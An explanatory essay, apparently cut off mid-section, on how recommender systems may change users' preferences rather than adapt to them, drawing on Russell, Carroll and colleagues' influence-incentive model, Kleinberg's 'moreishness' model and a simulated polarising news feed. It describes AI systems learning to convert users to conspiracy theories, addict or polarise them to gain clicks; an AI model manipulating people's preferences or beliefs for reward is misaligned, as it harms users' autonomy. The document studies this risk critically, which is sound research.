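# Algorithms that adapt to users' preferences and algorithms that change them

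## What is the difference between adapting to preferences and changing them?

Companies build recommender systems and chatbots to please users, which the software can do by learning what people already want and supplying it, or by changing what they want. A music service adapts to a listener when it detects that she likes jazz and plays more of it. It changes her preferences when months of its playlists give her a taste for jazz that she did not have before. The company may see no difference, since she keeps listening in both cases. But once the service has formed her taste, she can no longer judge independently how well it suits her.

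### What a recommender does

A recommender system is software that selects which items (posts, videos, products) a user sees. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the software first makes a quick, rough selection of a few hundred candidates, then ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each one. It bases this estimate mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past. "Engagement" covers any score that depends only on what users do from moment to moment, and platforms have chosen different ones. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails became widespread. Facebook used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. X published its feed code in January 2026, and the trade outlet PPC Land reported that it also ranks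 posts by predicted probability of engagement.

Companies use engagement as a stand-in for revenue and returning customers because they can see whether each post gets a click, but have no good way to trace revenue or return visits to the choice of one post. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, told Tech Policy Press that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back, and that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the platform. But what people click on is only a rough guide to what they prefer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that platforms need surveys and other data besides engagement to learn what users value over the long term.

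Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score, called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action from what it has observed so far. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied these ideas to a feed on a World Economic Forum podcast. The system has a click history, perhaps the last thousand items it showed and whether the user clicked each one, and the policy uses that history to choose the next item.

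The horizon is the number of future steps that the objective counts. A myopic system counts only the present step, so it shows whatever the user is most likely to click now. A system with a longer horizon may show something less clickable today if more clicks follow later. Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, which shrinks each later reward. Distant clicks count almost in full when the factor is close to one and not at all when it is zero. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes feeds as traditionally myopic but notes a growing trend toward training for long-term engagement.

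A feedback loop arises because the system learns from behaviour that its own output has influenced. The user clicks on what she sees, her clicks become training data, and the retrained system decides what she sees next. She cannot click on what the system never shows her, so an early wrong guess about what she likes can last a long time.

### Two causal directions

Adapting to preferences and changing them differ in the direction of cause and effect between a user's preferences and a system's output. A system is preference-adaptive to the extent that the user's preferences shape its output, as when a feed fills with cooking because she likes cooking. It is preference-modifying to the extent that its output shapes her preferences, whether or not anyone intended it, as when she comes to like cooking because the feed is full of it.

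*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents a causal diagram of a news feed. In its motivating example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The feed has identical records for them, yet an article on federal politics will probably interest only Alice. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for what a person cares about, separate from the record of clicks. One arrow leads from that variable to the person's later clicks, and another leads from today's recommendation to tomorrow's value of the variable. The second arrow means that the system can influence what a person cares about without observing it directly.

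Users' own behaviour may also change their preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite psychological research in which behaviour comes first and a new preference follows. If that is right, a designer who means only to change what people click may also change what they like.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the distinction into a formula. Their subject is predictive models that influence the very thing they predict. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a proposed replacement. D(φ) is the data people generate under the old model, D(θ) the data they generate under the new one, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of θ on data D. Then:

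Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + ( Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) )

This is true by arithmetic, because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It is useful because it separates two ways a model can reach a low error. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is small when the new model fits people as they already are. The difference in the large brackets is negative when deploying the model moves people to where it predicts them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. One model can do both, and its total error does not show how much each contributed.

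### Cooking and politics

Two systems can earn the same click rate even though one adapts to a user's preferences and the other changes them. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the cooking items she sees and 20% of the political items. Her feed is an even mix of the two, so she clicks on 40% of items overall. System A raises that rate to 60% by showing her only cooking. System B keeps the even mix but picks political items that increase her interest, until she clicks on 60% of political items too and her overall rate is also 60%.

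| | Feed | Click rate on cooking | Click rate on politics | Overall | Overall once the original feed returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | even mix | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| System A | cooking only | 60% | 20%, but none shown | 60% | 40% |
| System B | even mix | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The dashboard shows the same click rate for A and B. If the original feed were restored, with the same mix and kind of items as before, A's user would fall back to 40% because A changed only what she saw, while B's user would stay at 60% because B changed how she responds. When we apply the formula to clicks instead of errors, all of A's 20-point gain is learning and all of B's is steering.

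Most real systems will do some of both. Suppose System C shows three cooking items for every political one and also raises her click rate on political items from 20% to 40%. Her overall click rate rises from 40% to 55%. With her old preferences, the same feed would have reached 50%, so 10 of the 15 points come from adapting to her and 5 from changing her. Restoring the even mix gives 50%, which is 10 points above where she started. That is more than the 5 points from changing her under C's feed, because political items make up half of the restored feed but only a quarter of C's. The test detects that her preferences have changed, but the size of the effect it measures depends on which feed one restores.

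The test has other weak points. An election might have raised her interest in politics whatever she saw, so the test needs a baseline of similar users who stayed on the original feed throughout. B might also have just found better political articles. In that case her click rate would drop when the old ones came back, showing that B had only been adapting to her preferences. Even if the rate stays up, we can't tell from clicks alone whether she has a new taste, a new belief about why politics matters, or only a new habit.

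It is hard in practice to tell whether an intervention changed users' preferences, because the recommender also learns from their responses. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to encourage people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a change in the recommender rather than in the users' preferences. They argue that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity material than they wanted, and that the recommender updated when their responses to the campaign revealed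 this. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, though it would be hard to rule out that the campaign also increased users' interest in celebrities. Either way, ending an intervention does not restore the original feed. That also requires restoring the old recommendation policy and stopping it from learning while the test runs.

"Preference-adaptive" can also be confused with the philosophical term "adaptive preference". Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has formed it by adjusting to limited options, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. There the person adapts, while in a preference-adaptive system the software does. A single feed could involve both. If a year of seeing only cooking in her feed left A's user indifferent to politics, she would have an adaptive preference in the philosophers' sense, and System A would count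 as preference-modifying. Her click rate on the restored feed would then be below 40%.

### Side effect, reward and intention

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should handle shifting preferences, notes that systems can change what people want either on purpose or as a by-product of optimisation. It gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast, stimulating content. But "by-product" covers two situations that call for different remedies, and System B could have arisen in either.

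B's owner might require every feed to be half politics, for balance. The user's new interest is then purely a side effect, and nothing in the system's training depends on it. Such effects are hard to avoid. Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender policy will influence users' preferences to some extent.

The objective might instead reward the change. If B's items could raise her political click rate to 80%, the even mix would earn 70% and beat System A. A myopic system would not pursue this, because on the first day a political item earns 20% and a cooking item 60%. Training over a long horizon could find it, even if no engineer had thought of it, by trying policies that get fewer clicks on some days and keeping whichever gets the most overall. The change is a side effect if the system would still choose the same feed when the change brought no extra clicks.

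Designers may also intend to change users' preferences, often for reasons that many users would endorse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a project that used a browser extension to re-rank people's social media feeds for six months around the 2024 US election, to test whether other rankings would leave them less polarised. *Beyond expert users* (2026) studies simulated shoppers who have formed opinions on only some features of a product. An AI agent has up to five turns of conversation to help them work out the rest before they choose. The paper reports that leading language models did badly at this. Such cases are hard to classify as either adapting to preferences or changing them, since on some features the shopper has no preference yet for the agent to adapt to.

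### Russell's claim

The question became prominent through Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell writes that for an algorithm maximising clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on. The idea was not wholly new, as Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, cite a 2017 paper on the same incentive, but Kasirzadeh and Evans, like many others, take Russell's version as their starting point.

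Put together from the book and from the podcast, his reasoning goes like this:

1. The algorithm's objective is click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item it presents.
2. Its policy aims at the long-term rate of clicking, so effects on later clicks count.
3. What it shows can move people. Each nudge is slight, but a heavy user gets hundreds a day, for days on end.
4. A more predictable user is worth more, because the system can send her items she is likely to click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. (Russell finds it hard to imagine which articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on.)
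5. So a policy that moves users towards predictable positions collects more clicks than one that takes them as they are, and the algorithm learns such a policy.

A predictable user is profitable for a platform when she will almost always click on some kind of item that is in good supply. A user who reliably ignores everything is also perfectly predictable, but she earns the platform nothing. *Performative Power* (2022) similarly shows that a firm able to steer a population can get a lower prediction error than a firm that only learns, because it can push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

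Russell's argument does not depend on malice, or even on much intelligence. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he said that designers had expected the algorithms to show users more of what they already liked (New Statesman, 2021). On the podcast, he called the outcome a by-product and said that the algorithm does not know human beings exist and represents each person as a click history. Producers of clickbait and disinformation later exploit the process deliberately, and companies have a financial reason to leave the algorithm alone. Russell also granted that the available data were suggestive but not conclusive, because the platforms hold the records that would settle the question.

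Russell sees the feed as an example of a wider problem. As Quanta Magazine (2020) summarised his view, nobody can write everything people care about into a reward function, so a machine that pursues only what is written will go wrong on the rest. A feed's reward function counts clicks but omits, among other things, the user's stability of mind. Russell proposes building machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those are. Franklin and colleagues object that this is futile unless it accounts for AI's ability to change those preferences. Such a machine could also succeed by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to meet, rather than by meeting the ones they already have.

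## How can a changed preference be told from a changed belief or a changed choice?

A system that changes what people want and a system that only tells them something new can leave the same record of clicks. What a person chooses depends on the options in front of her, on what she believes about them, and on how much she values what she expects to get. Rosenberg (2009) notes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that economists need both tastes and expectations to explain a choice. When the choice changes, a change in either tastes or expectations could be the cause.

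Suppose that, on some scale, a good political video is worth 10 to a user, a bad one nothing, and scrolling on 3. She opens a video only if she expects more from it than from scrolling on. She thinks one in five political videos is good, so she expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 and scrolls on. A month later she opens these videos regularly. She may have come to believe that half of them are good, so that she expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. Or she may still think one in five is good but care so much more about politics that a good one is worth 25 to her, and 0.2 × 25 is also 5. Her clicks depend only on the product of how likely she thinks a video is to be good and how much a good one is worth to her. To tell which had changed, someone would have to ask her how many of the videos she expects to be good.

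Mistakes and weakness of will also make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it. The observer must also make normative assumptions, such as that people do not regularly act against their own interests. Without such an assumption, the observer cannot tell whether a woman who watches political videos every night is doing what she wants or wants to stop and keeps failing.

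### Four other explanations

In the earlier example, a user's click rate on political items rose from 20% to 60%. She may always have cared about her town's schools and only just learned that a local channel covers them.

A change in the options the feed shows her could have the same effect. Click rates depend on what else is on the screen, and if the feed drops its best cooking videos, a political item that she used to skip may be the best thing left. Restoring the original feed would test for this, because her old choices would return if the options had caused the change. It would not show whether she had changed her choices because she discovered the channel, since she would still know about it.

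Habit is harder to classify. Someone who has opened political videos every evening for six months may keep doing so without liking them any more than before. Franklin and colleagues include unconscious and automatic liking in their definition of preference, which makes a new habit close to a new preference. If a preference is instead how a person ranks her options, the habit counts only if she would also rank political videos higher when she stopped to compare. Franklin and colleagues also use a model from behavioural science that separates motivation from capability and opportunity. A longer train journey to work gives someone more opportunity to watch videos, regardless of her motivation.

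A preference may also seem to change because the way it is measured has changed. When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, a user who opened a lot of clickbait and left after ten seconds would have started to look uninterested in it, even though her behavior was the same.

### Does a new belief count as a new preference?

One objection to Russell's claim is that it mistakes new information for a change in preference. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and she then watches fifty of its videos, the algorithm gains clicks and is rewarded for making similar introductions, but she may want the same things as before. To establish his claim, Russell would have to show that algorithms change what people want even when people's information stays the same. A sceptic may also doubt that feeds gain much by changing preferences, since making people slightly more predictable probably helps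 little compared with showing them what they already like.

A field experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not show them, gives the objection some support. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 users for six months. For each user, they randomly split the 750 films that the site rated highest into three groups. The site recommended films only from the first group. The researchers asked users how good they expected some of the films in the first and second groups to be, which brought those films to mind. They asked nothing about the third group. Users watched about 3% of the films in the first group, about 1.4% in the second and 1.2% in the third.

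Awareness that the film existed therefore accounted for less than half of the effect. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations also worked by giving people information. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction. It also raised the chance that they opened the film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

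Expected enjoyment is awkward to measure because a user who predicts that she would give a Western four stars is judging both the film and her own taste. Her prediction could rise because she learned more about the film, or because months of recommendations gave her a taste for Westerns. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) points out that data on expected enjoyment can separate films a user skips because she is unsure of them from those she skips because she knows she dislikes that kind. It is harder to tell from such data whether she is predicting an old taste better or accurately predicting a new one.

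One test is whether the person's new interest would last if she lost the new belief. Suppose the user watches political videos because she has heard that the council plans to close her children's school. She wants a school nearby, as she always did, and would lose interest in the videos if she learned the report was false. The belief has changed how she ranks videos but not how she ranks the outcomes she cares about. If she learned the school was safe and still preferred council debates to cooking, that would be evidence of a new taste.

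By this test, the objection is right that introducing someone to the channel does not in itself change what she wants, except in the narrow sense that she now wants to watch it. But this is less of a defence for the platform than it seems, because an algorithm that maximises clicks gains as much from giving users a new belief, whether true or false, as from giving them a new taste. False beliefs can also harm people whose tastes stay the same. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends views on which people are well off to the extent that they get what they would want if they were informed. On such a view, a false report about the school could leave the user worse off by leading her to want things she would not want if she knew the truth.

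The test is hardest to apply to political opinions. Whether abortion should be legal is partly a question of medicine and law and partly one of values, and few people could say how much of their own opinion rests on each. An introduction may also lead to a change in preferences. Someone who has watched fifty videos from a channel may well have different tastes than when she started.

### When people choose what they do not want

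Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences". Most recommender systems depend on this inference. Franklin and colleagues note that platforms have largely abandoned systems that use people's own ratings, because those systems predict behaviour less well. But predicting behaviour is different from finding out what people want.

A party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from this example and model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform, but it can end a session only when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and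 colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones.

Let v be the average value of an item to system 2, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to system 1, which then carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". For a user who visits the platform, the expected results are:

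Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula the first term covers the part of the session that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the overrun. During the overrun the user gets nothing of value and loses W with every item. If the expected net benefit is negative, she stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Net benefit |
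|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the last two rows, though the user gains nothing from one and 10 from the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net benefit. If the platform increases moreishness any further, she quits, and a heavy user suddenly seems to have lost interest. The same holds in a version of the model where more moreish items are also more valuable.

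In this example, her sessions double in length only because the content differs, and her preferences stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues leave preference change out of the model, so what she watches today does not affect what she will enjoy tomorrow, as it would in a model of addiction. The model is also purely theoretical and gives no estimate of p on any real platform. Not everyone thinks that system 2's preferences should take priority. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

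Users may also make choices to influence what the algorithm learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, adapts the model so that system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes when offered the singer and 10 when offered calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she refuses more than two times in three. If she does, her record will look as though she no longer likes the singer, even though she is refusing only so that she can work. Shirali finds that this strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead, because each refusal means missing something they would have enjoyed. The strategy is much easier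 if users can signal disinterest through a little extra effort, such as an additional click.

### Preferences made in the asking

If behaviour cannot settle what people want, asking them may not settle it either. They may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of the question. Psychologists have also found a deeper difficulty, which is that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing and pricing both seem to show which bet someone prefers, yet they give opposite answers. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist at all if different methods rank the same options differently.

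Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In a later collection with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people sometimes do this from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. *Constructive Alignment* brings together related findings. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. After making a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The paper concludes that asking people about their preferences is itself an intervention.

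If this is right, a user may have no prior preference for a recommender to leave unchanged. A new subscriber to a music service who has never heard jazz has no ranking of jazz against folk, and whatever the service plays first will help to form one, even if it picks songs at random.

A new subscriber does seem to make up her preferences when a survey arrives, but it would be odd to say that someone who has collected jazz records for thirty years makes up her liking for jazz that way. *Constructive Alignment* itself reports that choosing changes preferences most often when they were already weak or uncertain.

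Researchers can still measure how feeds affect preferences that people construct when asked. Suppose they randomly assign people to two feeds and later ask both groups the same question in the same words. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feeds caused the difference, whether people recalled an existing ranking or formed one on the spot. The feeds may have changed only how people react to that wording, so it helps to ask in more than one way. The comparison shows only the effect of one feed relative to the other, since neither group necessarily has a preference unaffected by its feed that could serve as a neutral baseline.

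### Tastes that never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay where they are and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, economists should therefore look for a change in costs, incomes or information. They applied this to four difficult cases: addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. On their account, a listener who comes to love jazz has always wanted to enjoy music. Months of listening have taught her to get more enjoyment from each hour of jazz, which lowers the effective price of that enjoyment. Similarly, a habit saves her the effort of deciding afresh, and an advertisement gives her information, which may be false.

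It is hard to think of behaviour that would refute Stigler and Becker's view that preferences are stable. Whenever someone's choices change, an economist can look for something else that changed at the same time, treat it as an input to that person's preferences and call the preferences stable. If nothing visible fits, the economist can assume something invisible, such as skill in listening. On this view, no feed has ever changed anyone's preferences. A feed can still get someone hooked, but Stigler and Becker would attribute the change to her accumulated experience instead of her taste.

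The assumption that tastes are stable is more useful when researchers can observe the input that changed a user's behavior. If a user's new interest in politics comes only from new information, then giving the same information to similar people outside the feed should make them more interested in politics too. If it doesn't, calling the cause "information" only labels the change without explaining it. Stable tastes would also make it easier to say whether the feed had left the user better off, since the same standard would apply before and after.

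### What recommender research assumes

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say that researchers usually justify recommenders by their effect on welfare. The system estimates what users prefer and recommends items accordingly, and researchers assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification defective because it relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They outline an interdisciplinary research programme to give recommenders a sounder basis.

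Their criticism also matters here because an engineer who equates clicks with preferences could not distinguish adapting to preferences from changing them. Khosrowi and Beck also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. That doubt is probably more serious for some kinds of content than for others. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can be a fair sign that a user is happier when none of the content is moreish.

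*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) suggests that an app that recommends places to go should offer a safer option, or let the user choose unaided, if a suggestion may well leave her worse off. This would limit the damage from bad guesses, but the app would still need to estimate how much each suggestion benefits her. If her past choices are a poor guide to that, the app needs other evidence.

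### What a measurement would need

To show that a feed had changed how much people care about politics, researchers would need a comparison group, which they could form by randomly assigning users to that feed or a baseline feed. They would survey both groups before, during and some weeks after the trial, without letting the platform see the answers. They could also ask everyone to choose from the same fixed set of items, so that differences in what the feeds offered would not affect the choices. The late survey would give habits time to fade, though a strong one might last longer.

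The survey would need separate questions about facts and values. "How likely is the council to close the school?" measures a belief. "If the council were certain to close the school, would that matter more to you than a rise in your rent?" holds that belief fixed and measures how important the closure is to the respondent. If the groups disagreed about how likely closure was but agreed about its importance, the feed would seem to have changed beliefs and not values. A difference over its importance would point to a change in preferences, unless the feed had also changed beliefs that the question did not hold fixed, such as beliefs about how far away the next school is.

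The questions themselves would affect people. On MovieLens, just asking people about films seems to have made them slightly more likely to watch those films. Both groups should therefore get the same questions, and the researchers could survey some people in each group only at the end, to find out how much the earlier surveys influenced everyone else's answers.

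## Why would a system rewarded for pleasing users learn to change them?

A survey like this could show that a feed had changed what people want, but not why software designed only to get clicks had done so. Russell argued that changing users can earn more clicks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, turned this argument into a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

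### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function stays the same throughout. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, it can change, and the system's actions can affect how. A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

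- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as the items it could show her.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when the system takes action a in s and θ.
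- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which action a takes the world from s to s′. Each θ has its own reward function.

The system can influence the person through T, because the person's next cognitive state can depend on what the system does. Θ also includes more than preferences in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a new belief a new reward function, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two when learning a reward function from human feedback. The model therefore covers both the user who has heard that her children's school may close and the user who has come to like politics.

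A DR-MDP does not settle whose scores the system should maximise. For a recommender that learns from clicks, though, the training data more or less settle it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Over a horizon of H steps, the system maximises

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

where θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "real-time reward", and it is one of eight that they compare. It sounds harmless, since it asks only that people be satisfied at each moment.

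### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, Bob has no time for conspiracy theories and does not want to see any. At each step the system can either show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Nothing else in the world changes. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
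|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The system starts with Bob in his natural state, so he scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. He scores every later one at +100, because by then he has changed. The totals are:

| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
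| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. With a horizon of three or more, the best policy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted. If the system uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, converting him is better whenever the factor is above 0.55.

Converting Bob increases the system's reward because it can earn 100 a step from the new Bob and only 10 from the old one. Greater predictability, the reason Russell emphasised, does not explain this, since Bob is perfectly predictable in both states. So a system can also increase its reward by giving someone a more intense liking for something it can easily supply.

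One might object that the result depends on invented numbers. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first step at −1,000, or lower still for a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his scores too, and the two could keep answering each other with more extreme scores forever. They add that it is controversial whether the scores of a person's earlier and later selves can be added together at all. This is a fair worry about using real-time reward to measure Bob's welfare. It matters less for predicting what a recommender will do, because the software adds up clicks from both Bobs whether or not the total is meaningful.

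Carroll and colleagues also imagine a much more benign case with the same payoffs as Bob's. An AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman off the couch. She dislikes the nudges at first but wants more of them once she has some energy. Because the payoffs are the same in both cases, we cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether the influence is bad.

### What counts as an incentive

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing it with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. A person's reward function may still change under that policy, and they call the distribution of courses it could take its natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy preserved the natural evolution,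 the system could do equally well without influencing anyone, so there would be no incentive in this sense.

A feed has to show something, so it is unclear what would count as inaction. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Their definition also covers side effects. If System B's owner requires an even mix of cooking and politics, and every such feed makes the user more political, there is an influence incentive even though the system gains nothing from the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower test, which fits Russell's claim better. They ask whether the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on preferences. System B's policy would have been the same, so it doesn't meet this test.

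Bob's case is an instance of a more general result, Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper. The theorem applies to a finite DR-MDP in which the person has two possible reward functions and nothing happens at random. She starts with the first, and the system can permanently switch her to the second by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach. If some policy would earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than any policy could earn from the unchanged one, then maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive when the horizon is long enough.

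The reason is that the system gives up reward once to change her but gains reward at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but it would if he never recovered. The theorem does not give the time needed for the gains to exceed the loss. If a platform lost 1,000 clicks by changing a user and then gained one extra click per hundred items, it would have to show that user 100,000 items to make up the loss. Someone who saw 300 items a day would reach that number in about eleven months.

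A system can also influence people without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup is worth 25 points, and the player also gets up to one point of enjoyment each time she does a job she likes. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves handling onions can get two more points per soup than one who loves handling plates. In this model, people come to enjoy whatever job they do. A robot that maximises the player's reward could therefore gain by blocking her way to the plates until she switches to onions and comes to enjoy handling them. But the gain is small. If blocking her cost the team one soup, worth 26 points to a player who loves plates, they would have to make 13 more soups to recover the loss.

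### Why a shorter horizon is not always safer

Carroll and colleagues note that earlier researchers disagreed about whether engineers should keep horizons short, which might seem to be the lesson of Bob's case. Some recommended myopic systems, while others gave examples of bad influence that a myopic system would choose and a far-sighted one would not. Carroll and colleagues' explanation is that the horizon matters in several ways at once.

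A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 50 steps to change someone's view, a system that trains on episodes of 10 steps can never learn how to do it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first, as happened with Bob at the third step. But it can also discourage influence that raises reward at first and lowers it later.

An example from the paper's appendix combines all of these. A system can leave a person alone and earn 1 point a step, or it can try to influence her, and it has to stick with its first choice. Influencing her takes two steps, and the system loses 10 points at each. After that it earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on, and the reward eventually falls below zero.

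| Horizon | Leave her alone | Influence her | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Leave her alone (one step is too short to change her) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Leave her alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence her |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence her |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave her alone |

Influencing users is the better policy only for horizons between 6 and 15 steps. An engineer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10, hoping to make the system safer, would create an incentive to influence users.

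Clickbait is the most familiar case in which a longer horizon helps. It gets more clicks than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions people with the feed, and they then click less. Suppose a trusting user is worth 12 points when the feed shows her clickbait and 10 when it shows her news, but one piece of clickbait disillusions her permanently, after which she is worth only 5 whatever it shows. A myopic system picks clickbait, for 12 points against 10. Over ten steps, showing only news earns 100 points, while starting with clickbait earns 12 + 9 × 5 = 57. The best ten-step policy is to show news nine times and then clickbait once, for 102 points, because the user becomes disillusioned too late to lower the total. If the system instead makes a new ten-step plan at every step, it never shows the clickbait, because the last step of its plan is always nine steps away.

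Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the approach worked. They also warn that a horizon long enough to stop rewarding clickbait might be long enough for the system to learn to addict people. This warning is hypothetical, but it shows why no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

### A simulated news feed

An incentive in this sense is a fact about the best policies, and a real learning algorithm might never find them. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to see whether a standard one would. Their feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. There are five kinds of user:

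| User | Clicks on left-wing items | Clicks on centrist items | Clicks on right-wing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These are only the starting probabilities. Whenever the feed shows a left-wing or right-wing user an item from the other side, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on her own side's items by a random factor that averages more than one, with the chance capped at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on a 2018 finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

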